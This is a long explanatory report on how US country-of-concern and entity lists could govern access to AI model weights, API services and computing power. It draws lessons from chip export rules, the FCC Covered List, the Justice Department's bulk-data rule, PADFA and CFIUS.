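# Country-of-concern lists as a way to control access to AI model weights, APIs and computing power

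## What a country-of-concern list is, and what it would control in AI

A country-of-concern list identifies the foreign countries that a government treats as national security threats under a particular law or rule. The law or rule limits what those countries, and the companies and people tied to them, may buy, own or receive. The United States has written such lists into its rules on telecommunications equipment, personal data, investment and advanced computer chips. The lists differ in which countries they include and in what they are called ("foreign adversary" is a common equivalent).

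The US government already uses a list to decide who may freely receive the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. It is much less settled whether a list could also control trained models, or the online services through which most customers use them.

The Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024) use a country-of-concern list to protect Americans' bulk personal data. They prohibit some transactions in that data and restrict others when the other party is a listed country or someone tied to one. The listed countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. According to the eCFR's *Determination of countries of concern*, the government's online text of the regulation as of July 2026, the Attorney General chose them with the agreement of the Secretaries of State and Commerce. To list a country, the Attorney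 General must find that its government has a record of conduct "significantly adverse" to US security, either over a long period or in serious single instances, and that it poses a significant risk of exploiting the data.

These findings apply only to the data rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, uses a slightly longer list when a company applies to sell certain AI chips to China. The applicant must name any remote users tied to the six countries above, Belarus or Macau.

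### The four parts of a list-based control

A country-of-concern control combines a list of countries with a rule for which companies and people count as belonging to them (the attribution rule), a description of the transactions covered, and the exceptions and licences that still allow those companies and people some access.

A government can write a new list of countries, as the Attorney General did, or use an existing one. For chips, BIS relies largely on Country Group D:5, its group of countries under a US arms embargo, and adds Macau. China is in D:5, and for this purpose China includes Hong Kong, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

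How a rule assigns buyers to countries matters because most buyers are companies, and a company can open a subsidiary almost anywhere. If only the delivery address counted, a Chinese firm could have its chips delivered to Singapore. Since November 2023, BIS has therefore also required a licence for advanced chips going to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever those subsidiaries operate. In 2025, exporters began to doubt that this requirement still applied, after BIS announced that it would not enforce a broader chip regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that it did, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains. The Justice Department's data rule instead uses the term "covered person", which can apply to someone because of ownership, location, employment or designation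 by name.

How much a country-of-concern list restricts depends on which transactions the rule covers, because a listed country may buy anything else. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, once sold the V100 as its leading data-centre chip. In late 2025, a Chinese buyer could get a V100 without a licence but needed a licence for its successor, the A100.

The everyday phrase "banned from China" is misleading because it blurs the difference between a ban and a licence requirement. A ban forbids a transaction outright, while a licence requirement forbids it until an agency gives permission. The agency's review policy then determines how often it does so. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse applications unless they see a strong reason to grant them. In case-by-case review, they start without that presumption. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced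 Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, moved some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Nvidia H200 and AMD's rival MI325X became eligible for this review. Applicants have to show, among other things, that the buyer will screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory has to test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

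China stayed on the list when Washington agreed in December 2025 to H200 sales, so the list alone did not show the change, but the practical effect was large. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the most powerful Nvidia chip available in the United States with the most powerful one that Nvidia could export under the controls. The first had 23.6 times the computing power of the second before the agreement and 3.54 times afterwards. These figures compare single chips at their theoretical peak and don't measure how many H200s BIS would license.

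### Naming countries and naming companies

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names companies and organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by US export rules. Officials can add a company only if they know it exists and have a reason to single it out, so the list is precise but always somewhat out of date. A listed company can try to buy through a new affiliate that is not on the list. On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule to prevent this, known as the 50 percent rule, which also covered companies that listed parties own by half or more. BIS (2025) then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, unless the agency extended the suspension.

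Unlike a list of named companies, a country list covers a new company from the day it is founded, as long as the attribution rule ties that company to a listed country. Officials need no evidence about the company's conduct, so the list also covers many firms that have done nothing of concern. The US chip controls use both kinds of list, so an exporter has to check which country a buyer is tied to and whether BIS has named it.

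### Weights, APIs and computing power

In US law, exporting something has traditionally meant sending it abroad, such as by shipping a machine or transmitting software code over a network. Only some of what AI companies sell fits that idea.

Model weights fit this kind of control best. They are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored as files, and sending them to another country is an export in the traditional sense. Anyone who holds them can run the model without its developer. They can also be copied at almost no cost, so a single transfer can lead to any number of copies, which nobody can recall. When a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download (open weights), people in listed countries get them at the same time as everyone else. A control on weights therefore has to work before the first copy gets out. Afterwards, a government can still punish whoever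 released the file, but people who have the weights can keep using the model.

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an export control classification, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the classification on 19 November 2026.

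An API (application programming interface) lets customers send questions to a model and receive answers while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. API access is the easiest of the three to withdraw, because the provider can refuse or close an account at any time. It is harder to cover under export law, because the weights that a government would want to keep from a listed country are never transferred. Even if the law can reach API access, the provider has to know who its customers are, and it cannot take back answers it has already given, which a customer may use to train another model (a practice called distillation).

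A company can get computing power by buying chips or by renting time on chips in someone else's data centre over a network, which is called remote access. Chips are the most traditional of the things to control here, because they pass through customs, exist in limited numbers and can only be copied in a factory. After delivery, though, the seller has little control over them, and they stay useful for a while. AI developers have trained leading models on recent chip generations for roughly four years, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that warned against the H200 sales.

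A supplier that rents out chips, like one that offers an API, keeps control of the hardware and can cut off the customer. But a renter runs its own programs, so it can train a model on the chips, copy the weights to its own computers, and keep using them after the rental ends.

For years the controls largely did not cover this second form. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one, and Del Sozzo and colleagues make the same point about data centres in unrestricted countries. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule that brings remote access closer to the controls on physical shipment by requiring a licence for chips bound for data centres that serve such customers on a large scale.

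The title of that announcement refers to "American Super Intelligence Technology", where "super intelligence" means AI. AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human ability. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Agencies have since written "super intelligence" or "SI" for the same chips and models, though some were still writing "AI" in early December, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*.

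### Measuring computing power

A rule on chips has to separate the powerful ones from the rest, and BIS does this mainly with a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC TOPS × *b*

A multiply–accumulate (MAC) operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. MAC TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of these operations per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each operation involves a multiplication and an addition. The term *b* is the length in bits of the numbers the chip is processing. Chips usually run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. Multiplying by *b* offsets this, so a chip that doubles its speed when its numbers are half as long has the same TPP either way. If TPP differs between lengths, the highest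 value is used.

IFP puts the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. That figure counts multiplications and additions separately, so the TPP is 8 × 1,979, or 15,832. The main control threshold is 4,800. Nvidia designed the weaker H20 to comply with the thresholds, and IFP's figure for it (296 trillion operations at 8 bits) gives a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which one of the lower control bands begins. BIS has partly allowed for such designs with a second measure, performance density, which divides TPP by the area of the chip. It can also require a licence for a chip that passes both tests. By December 2025, the H20 needed a licence for export to China.

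TPP leaves out memory, although the speed of running a trained model is usually limited by how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, not by how fast it does arithmetic. The H200 has the same TPP as the older H100, yet Nvidia reports that it can run language models up to twice as fast because it has more and faster memory. TPP is also an unreliable way to compare chip generations. By IFP's figures, a chip from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, has a TPP of 60,000 with 4-bit numbers and 40,000 with 8-bit ones. The rule uses the higher score, although developers in late 2025 were not yet using the extra 4-bit speed for training.

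A buyer can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, so BIS also adds up TPP across chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its threshold this way, at 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H200s.

No comparable unit exists for a file of weights or an API account. A government that wants a country-of-concern list for AI has to decide whether such a list can govern weights, APIs and computing power. If it can, the rule has to specify which countries are listed, who counts as belonging to them, which transactions are covered, and what a listed buyer may still have under licence.

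## The record in telecommunications

US regulators have kept a list of high-risk foreign suppliers of telecommunications equipment since 2021. Its history shows how companies respond to such a list and what enforcing one costs. The comparison with AI is limited because the telecommunications rules keep foreign equipment out of the United States, whereas the chip controls keep American products away from foreign buyers. Keeping equipment out is easier, since nearly every device that emits radio signals needs the regulator's approval before anyone can import it or sell it there.

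### The Covered List

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) publishes the Covered List, a list of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. It does so under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which Congress passed in March 2020. Congress and other agencies make the security judgments behind the list. *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Pan, 2024), a ruling of the federal appeals court in Washington, sets out four kinds of finding that oblige the FCC to add an entry. One is a definition that Congress wrote into a 2018 defence law. The other three come from the Commerce Department, a national security agency and an interagency body with security expertise.

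The first list, of 12 March 2021, covered equipment from five Chinese companies that the 2018 law had named: the network suppliers Huawei and ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. Its effect was modest, because carriers could no longer spend federal subsidies on the equipment but could still buy it with their own money. Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act in November 2021, and a year later the FCC stopped authorising new equipment on the list.

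The stop on authorisations covered all telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from Huawei and ZTE, but only equipment for certain purposes, such as public safety or guarding government buildings, from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. The FCC cannot tell how a camera will be used when its maker applies for authorisation, so it required each of these three companies to submit a plan for keeping its products away from those purposes. It would authorise none of a company's equipment until it had approved that company's plan. By 26 June 2026 it had not approved any of the plans (FCC *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026).

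### From companies to countries

Since 2025 the FCC has added rules that depend on where a product comes from, as well as on who made it.

| When | What the FCC restricted | What decides whether the restriction applies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Subsidies for listed equipment | The company that made it |
| November 2022 | New authorisations of listed equipment | The company that made it |
| 2024 | Equipment with built-in Kaspersky software | The company that made the software |
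| May 2025 | Test laboratories (a separate rule, not a list entry) | Who owns or controls the laboratory |
| October 2025 | Devices with listed companies' radio modules | The company that made the module |
| December 2025 | Drones and their critical components | Production in any foreign country |
| March 2026 | Consumer routers | Production in any foreign country |
| July 2026 | Power inverters and advanced robots | Production in any foreign country |
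| October 2026 | Devices with listed companies' chips and similar parts | The company that made the part |

The laboratory rule is the closest of these to a country-of-concern list. Laboratories test devices before the FCC authorises them, and about 75% of certified devices are tested in laboratories in China, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025). The rule excludes any laboratory that a "prohibited entity" controls, directs or owns at least 10% of. Prohibited entities include the companies on several government lists, including BIS's Entity List, and the countries that the Commerce Department calls foreign adversaries.

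The entries for drones, routers, inverters and robots do not use the adversary list, so a drone from Japan is covered just as one from China is. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) calls the prohibition neutral between countries on its face but widely understood to target Chinese technology. Only the drone entry also singles out particular Chinese firms. According to Mondaq, it covers the communications and video equipment of DJI and Autel by reference to a defence law, and extends to their subsidiaries, affiliates, joint ventures and licensing partners. DJI would therefore remain restricted even if it moved production to the United States.

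A ban this wide needs exceptions, and these make it close to a licensing system for the world's router makers. A manufacturer can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for a conditional approval. *Covered List Roundup* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, reports that applicants must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. By the end of April 2026, routers from Netgear, Adtran, Amazon and eero had temporary approvals.

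The FCC also considered a true country-of-concern rule for components, which would have banned parts from every company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction. In July 2026 it declined to adopt the rule because it had too little evidence to support one so broad, but it kept the option open, according to its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). For finished products, the Covered List went directly from a handful of companies to every foreign country, without a stage limited to adversaries.

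### The Commerce Department's country test

The Commerce Department issued its own rules on technology from foreign adversaries in January 2021, under a 2019 executive order on the supply chain for information and communications technology. At the time, the department's list of foreign adversaries was China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the government of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. The rules, now Part 791 of the department's regulations, let it review and prohibit US transactions in technology from anyone "owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of" a listed adversary.

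Most of this test's reach comes from the word "jurisdiction". The test covers a private company with no state shareholders if the company is organised under Chinese law, because the Chinese government can give it legal orders. Ownership thresholds matter for subsidiaries outside China, but they are only one part of the test.

Commerce has used the test in two ways. In June 2024 it banned one company, the Russian cybersecurity firm Kaspersky, from supplying antivirus and security software to Americans, including through other firms that build the software into their own products. The case number dates from 2021, so the decision took about three years. The order stopped new sales in July 2024 and software updates at the end of September, but it did not require anyone to delete existing copies.

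As issued in January 2025, the Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule prohibits the import and sale of passenger vehicles whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from a supplier tied to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and a ban on connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030, so carmakers had about two years to change software suppliers and about five to change hardware. The rule names no company and, like other country-based rules, covers new Chinese suppliers automatically.

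In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, Peter Jeydel, a lawyer at Troutman, argues that the FCC's run of new Covered List entries raises serious questions about the purpose of the Commerce office behind these rules. He has a point about overlap. The FCC can block a product by withholding an approval its maker needs anyway, while Commerce had to build its case against Kaspersky from scratch.

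### How listed equipment still got in

Companies have long sold the same device under several brands, and FCC procedures made this easy. A company could put its own name on another's authorised product and obtain a new FCC identification number without submitting new test data. If it applied on its own behalf, nothing in the filing linked the new number to the old one. Listed equipment is still illegal after relabelling, but it is hard to find.

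The FCC gives the example of Eken, a Chinese maker of video doorbells. In February 2024 researchers revealed flaws that let hackers watch customers' home video, and an FCC commissioner publicly raised the matter. Twelve days later a company called Converge Beauty obtained new FCC ID numbers for electrically identical doorbells, using a filing signed by Eken employees. Eken was not on the Covered List, and the FCC later proposed a fine of about $730,000 for false statements about its US agent. The case still shows how quickly a product can acquire a new name. An AI company that refuses customers by name has less evidence than the FCC did, because a new API customer submits no test report or circuit diagram to compare with an earlier customer's.

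Relabelling also raises the harder question of who "produced" a device. The FCC counts any company with substantial responsibility for its design, development, manufacture or assembly. Eagle Electronics, an American module maker, has asked for an exception where the original design is foreign but a US company controls the later design and all software updates. Telit Cinterion, a competitor, wants a wider definition that would also include whoever signs the firmware or holds the encryption keys. The same question applies to American products built on Chinese open-weight models.

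Listed companies could also sell parts for other companies' products. Until recently, the FCC would refuse a device made by Huawei but could approve the same device if another company made it with Huawei's chips. The FCC first proposed closing this gap in 2021, according to its July 2026 account. It dealt with radio modules in October 2025, and on 13 October 2026 it extended the ban to "logic-bearing" hardware, which includes semiconductors and other parts that process data or run their own firmware. Nine days later it blocked the first two products, a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera. Both contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*).

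Manufacturers now have to know who made the chips in their products and whether a listed company owns the chipmaker. *Covered List Roundup* notes that there is no central list of companies owned by listed ones. The FCC considered banning every component from a listed company but decided against it because manufacturers would have had to trace thousands of inputs, and the agency expected higher prices and shortages.

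The largest gap was equipment the FCC had already authorised. Its 2022 rules blocked new models but left earlier approvals in place, so importers could keep selling older Huawei and Hikvision products for more than three years. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the agency that these were often "functionally identical" to the banned ones. In June 2026 the FCC prohibited further import and sale of the older models, effective ten days after official publication. It had first proposed thirty days from the announcement, and rejected calls for a longer transition because sellers might use the time to flood the market.

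Even this ban is partial. Older Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera models remain legal to import for unlisted purposes. FDD (2026) notes that owners may keep any listed equipment they already have. The FCC refused, however, to exempt spare parts.

Existing devices also complicated the new bans on foreign drones and routers. An October 2025 rule barred modifications to authorised equipment that had since become covered, and the FCC counted software updates as modifications. Applied to every foreign router, the rule would have cut off security fixes for devices already in American homes. The FCC issued waivers that run until 2029. It later also allowed some hardware changes to existing routers because manufacturers could not get the original parts.

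### What the court struck down

The US subsidiaries of Hikvision and Dahua challenged the 2022 order. They argued that their cameras did not belong on the Covered List, and that the FCC had too broadly defined one of the listed purposes, surveillance of "critical infrastructure".

They lost on the first point. Pan held that Congress knew the cameras were on the list when it passed the Secure Equipment Act, and had thereby ratified the list as it stood. The court did not decide whether the FCC had been right to list the cameras. It added that judges should defer to the government on national security, especially when Congress had singled out these products more than once.

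The companies won on the second point. The FCC had defined critical infrastructure as anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy or 55 national functions, such as supplying water. The companies argued that this definition could cover coffee shops, used car lots and dry cleaners, and the FCC did not rebut the argument. At the hearing, its lawyers could not name any infrastructure that the definition left out. In April 2024, the court threw out the definition as arbitrary and told the FCC to write another.

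The victory did little to help the companies. The FCC would not approve any sales plan until it had a new definition, which it adopted only in July 2026. The freeze on Hikvision's new models stayed in place in the meantime. The new definition drops "connected to" and covers systems that are vital to the country and are used in the 16 sectors to perform one of the 55 functions. Hikvision says the practical difference is small.

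In December 2025 Hikvision filed a second case in the same court, over the FCC's power to limit authorisations it has already granted. The court heard oral argument on 6 October 2026, and the judges did not seem persuaded by the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The 2024 ruling suggests that courts would be reluctant to question which companies or countries an AI list treats as threats, particularly if Congress named them. They would be more willing to question a vague description of what the rule covers, and phrases such as "advanced model" or "large-scale access" could be too vague.

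### What it cost to remove Huawei and ZTE

The FCC has required owners to remove listed equipment in only one large programme, "rip and replace", which reimburses carriers for removing Huawei and ZTE equipment. It is open to carriers with 10 million customers or fewer, so it covers a small part of the national network.

In 2020, the estimated cost of replacing Chinese equipment in US carriers' networks was $1.8 billion. By early 2022 carriers had applied for $5.6 billion, according to The Verge's *The cost of ripping and replacing Chinese cellular equipment has ballooned*, while Congress had provided $1.9 billion. Sbeglia Nin (2024), in *FCC requests more rip-and-replace funding*, reported that by May 2024 the FCC put the need at $4.98 billion. That is roughly $40 million for each of the programme's 126 projects.

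The shortfall delayed the removal. The FCC says it could at first offer carriers only about 39.5% of their approved costs. In December 2024 Congress allowed it to borrow the remaining $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC repaid the loan from a radio spectrum auction that raised $3.572 billion.

By June 2026, more than five years after the first Covered List, carriers had finished the physical work in 53 of the 126 projects, up from 13 six months earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). Only 12 had completed the final paperwork. The main deadline had passed on 8 May, and the FCC gave 30 carriers between three and six more months. In *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, Neenan (2026) attributes the repeated delays to the funding gap.

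Refusing equipment at the start appears far cheaper than removing it later, although nobody has measured the two costs on the same basis. The FCC puts the one-time cost of its July 2026 order at no more than $300 million. Almost all of that is what online shops would spend to display FCC numbers. The agency gave no separate estimate for redesigning products because it expected few manufacturers to need to do so. Refusal also causes losses that don't appear in a federal budget. One electrical contractor told the FCC that Hikvision products brought in all of its revenue, and the agency offered such dealers no compensation.

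With AI, removal could be impossible however much the government spent. The FCC could pay to remove Huawei equipment because the carriers were American companies under its authority. The United States cannot remove chips from a Chinese data centre or delete a copied file of weights there. API access and rented computing power are closer to the Kaspersky case because they depend on continuing service from the provider. Antivirus software needs constant updates from its maker, so Commerce could make Kaspersky's product steadily less useful without touching customers' computers.

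## The record in data and investment rules

The Justice Department's data security rule stops American companies from handing personal data to buyers in listed countries. It is a closer precedent for AI controls than the telecommunications rules because it restricts what leaves the United States, and because data is as easy to copy as model weights. The Department of Justice describes the programme as "effectively export controls" in *Data Security*. The investment rules control foreign investment in American companies and American investment in Chinese ones.

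### How the data rule works

The rule, Part 202 of title 28 of the federal regulations, took effect on 8 April 2025. It was issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. It applies to American companies that knew or should have known they were dealing with a listed country or a covered person (someone tied to such a country).

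According to the eCFR, any change the Attorney General makes to the list of six countries applies even to deals already under way. By contrast, the FCC's 2022 ban did not apply to equipment it had already authorised.

For most data, the rule applies only above certain quantities, which the Department of Justice (2025) set according to how sensitive the data is. The threshold is more than 100 people for human genomic data, 1,000 devices for precise location data, 10,000 people for health or financial records, and 100,000 people for ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to Social Security numbers. A company must add up everything it has given the same foreign party over twelve months, so splitting a sale into small batches does not avoid the threshold. Government-related data, such as records marketed as belonging to military personnel, has no minimum.

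Removing names or encrypting the records does not change the count. Lee Licata, who helped run the programme as a Justice Department official, explains why in the Lawfare article *Closing the Front Door* (2026). Licata describes a 2019 New York Times investigation in which reporters used supposedly anonymous phone locations to follow a Secret Service agent closely enough to reconstruct the president's whereabouts.

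The restrictions then depend on the kind of deal. The rule prohibits data brokerage, which means selling data or licensing access to it when the buyer did not collect it from the people concerned. It also prohibits any covered deal that gives a listed country or covered person bulk genomic and similar biological data. An American company may hire a covered person, buy services from one or accept investment from one if it follows security requirements written by CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, which are meant to keep the covered person away from the data itself. A company that substitutes its own security measures breaks the rule, even if it believes they work. Since October 2025, companies with such deals have also needed a yearly independent audit, and they must keep their records for ten years.

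The definition of brokerage is wide enough to include a database membership or the user data that an app passes to an advertising exchange. In one of the rule's examples, the American subsidiary of a company headquartered in a listed country trains a chatbot on Americans' health records and sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent. The chatbot reproduces some of those records when given the right prompts. The Department of Justice treats the subscription as a prohibited sale of data because the subsidiary knew or should have known that customers could extract the records. In this one case, US law already treats access to a model as a transfer of data the model contains. Because the reasoning is meant to protect the records, a chatbot that disclosed no personal data would fall outside the rule.

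The data rule also mostly leaves out deals without payment. An American scientist can share bulk genomic data with a co-author in a listed country while working on a journal article, and this is not data brokerage as long as neither gives the other anything of value in return. A rule on model weights that likewise applied only to commercial deals would miss weights that a developer gives away. IEEPA also does not let the president restrict trade in "information or informational materials", and the data rule repeats this limit. The Justice Department takes the phrase to mean expressive works such as publications and films, not bulk records. Developers who publish model weights would probably argue that the exemption covers their weights.

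### Binding buyers in other countries

A ban on selling data to China is easy to get round if a company in a third country can buy the data and resell it. Section 202.302 of the rule therefore restricts sales to foreign buyers who are not covered persons. An American company may sell them bulk data only if the contract forbids them to resell or license it to a listed country or a covered person. The American company must report a breach to the Justice Department within 14 days of learning of it or suspecting it.

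An American business may sell genomic data to a European firm with no tie to any listed country, but the sale is prohibited if the contract lacks a clause barring the buyer from reselling the data to those countries. Without that clause, the seller has broken the rule even if the data never leaves Europe. The government can prove the violation from the contract, without following the data through a chain of foreign companies.

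The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) published model wording for such contracts. It goes slightly further than the text of the rule because the buyer also promises not to let others make a forbidden sale and to tell the American seller immediately if it suspects that a covered person has gained access.

The clause has gaps that matter for anyone copying it for chips or API accounts. It covers brokerage, but not service contracts. In a Justice Department example, an American DNA-testing company stores its customers' genomes with a foreign cloud company, some of whose staff live in a listed country. Unless someone arranged this to evade the rule, neither the storage contract nor the employment of those staff is prohibited or restricted. The clause also stops the European buyer from selling to a Chinese company, but does not expressly require the buyer to put the same promise into a contract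 with a Korean one. The seller must report what it learns, but does not have to inspect anything.

A separate ban on evasion covers some of these cases, such as when a company signs a contract with a foreign firm that it knows, or should know, is a shell for a covered person. Investigators then have to prove what the deal was for, which is much harder than reading a contract.

Another reporting duty may be more useful to a regulator. An American company that refuses a prohibited data sale must report the offer within 14 days, even if its software refused it automatically. The report must give the would-be buyer's name and location, if known. If AI providers had the same duty, the government would learn which listed users had tried one provider and might try another.

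### Data brokers and the 2024 act

Congress passed a narrower law in April 2024, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFA). It bars data brokers from making Americans' sensitive data available to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to any entity that one of them controls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces it. According to the FTC's warning letter to brokers, the law took effect on 24 June 2024, and the agency treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

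PADFA sets no minimum quantity of data, as Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement* points out, so selling a single person's health record could violate it. It is otherwise much narrower than the Justice Department's rule, because it applies only to companies selling data they did not collect themselves and has no resale clause.

On 9 February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 data brokers. The letters urged the brokers to review their practices and listed the kinds of data the act covers, including health, financial, genetic and location data, according to Orrick's *FTC warns data brokers of possible violations* (2026). Another law firm's note, *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Data Brokers on PADFA Compliance* (2026), calls the act a high-priority enforcement issue for the agency. But warning letters are a mild form of enforcement, and these came almost 20 months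 after the act took effect.

### What brokers asked of their buyers

In a study published in November 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as international buyers and approached American brokers that advertised data on serving members of the military. They paid between 12 and 32 cents a record and obtained information on nearly 30,000 service members and 5,000 of their friends and relatives. At those prices, the service members' records would have cost less than $10,000. The files included home addresses, health conditions and financial details, and the researchers could pick out people living near particular bases.

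Licata notes that no law forbade the sales at the time. Today the brokers would need a contract clause barring resale to listed countries, and the rules would cover any quantity of the data because the brokers marketed it as military. But a foreign intelligence service posing as a marketing firm in an unlisted country would sign the clause and could then ignore it, unless the broker checked who the buyer was.

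Journalists have had similar results. The Department of Justice's rule cites a November 2024 WIRED investigation in which reporters obtained phone location data for Germany from an American broker. They found 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel, an air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons. According to Licata, US Central Command confirmed in April 2026 that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch American personnel in the Persian Gulf. The confirmation does not establish who sold the data or whether the sale was illegal.

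Some data brokers seem not to know where their data goes. California requires brokers to state each year whether they have sold or shared data with "foreign actors", meaning the governments of the four PADFA countries and companies based there. *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, named 33 that had answered yes. The state registry has more than 500 brokers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). Within two days of EPIC's publication, seven of the 33 told the group that their filings were wrong.

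The California figure is not a count of violations. A broker could answer yes after selling a small file of ordinary data, which the federal rules allow. It could also wrongly answer no. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that the state's enforcement staff have found inaccurate registrations, which carry a fine of $200 a day.

### Enforcement of the data rule

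The Justice Department largely held back from enforcing Part 202 for the rule's first three months, under a policy that ended on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors were already looking into possible violations by that month, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. In August 2026, Licata described the programme as largely inert, with no civil enforcement action yet and companies still waiting for licences and official opinions on what they may do.

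Licata helped build the programme and is arguing for its survival, so this judgment is not neutral, but the budget supports it. The Justice Department estimated that the programme needs about $15 million a year, and the administration's 2027 budget request contains nothing for it. The penalties themselves are heavy, with a civil maximum under the rule of $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation.

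Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers are exploring lawsuits tied to the federal rules on foreign data transfers. There is also pressure to extend controls to AI training data. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that American firms are selling such data to Chinese laboratories and that the government could stop them under existing law.

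### Foreign investment in American companies

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of nine federal departments and agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. It can impose conditions on a deal or recommend that the president block it. A 2018 law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, extended its reviews beyond takeovers to some minority stakes in companies with critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The law also required parties to certain deals to notify the committee.

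CFIUS can review a buyer from any country and has no list of hostile ones. It does list four "excepted foreign states": Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Qualifying investors from these countries avoid review of their minority stakes and skip some compulsory filings, though CFIUS can still review them if they try to take control of a company. To qualify, an investor has to pass tests on where it is based and on the nationality of its directors and main owners, so a Chinese fund can't qualify just by opening an office in London.

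Export-control lists also affect investors from hostile countries, because they help determine who must file. Filing can be compulsory if the American company would need an export licence to send its technology to the investor. A change in chip or software controls can therefore affect an investor who never buys a chip.

CFIUS reviews deals one at a time, which suits a large acquisition better than a flow of small transactions. The Justice Department gave this as one reason for the data rule, since CFIUS cannot stop a foreign company from simply buying data. Licata adds that the committee struggled even with deals within its authority, such as the Chinese internet company Tencent's investments in the American game makers Epic and Riot.

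Suing a buyer that resists CFIUS is also new. *In First For DOJ, Action Signals New CFIUS Enforcement Era* (Dasgupta, 2026) describes a Justice Department filing of 9 February 2026 as the first of its kind. Faegre Drinker (2026) describes a government complaint against a Chinese company. According to the government, the company neither accepted conditions nor gave up its deal after CFIUS found a risk to products used by the military.

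Chinese investment in the United States fell sharply around the time of the 2018 reform, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the fall to the law. Rhodium Group, a research firm that tracks completed deals, counted about $46 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2016, $29 billion in 2017 and $5 billion in 2018. Congress passed the reform in August 2018, and its main regulations took effect only in February 2020, so most of the fall happened before the new powers existed. Beijing had tightened its own controls on money leaving China from late 2016, and CFIUS was already taking a harder line under its old powers. Investors may also have pulled back because they expected the law, and the figures cannot separate these causes.

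### American investment in Chinese technology

The Treasury's outbound investment rule, Part 850 of title 31, took effect on 2 January 2025. It covers American investment in companies tied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. It bans some of these investments and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others within 30 days of completing them.

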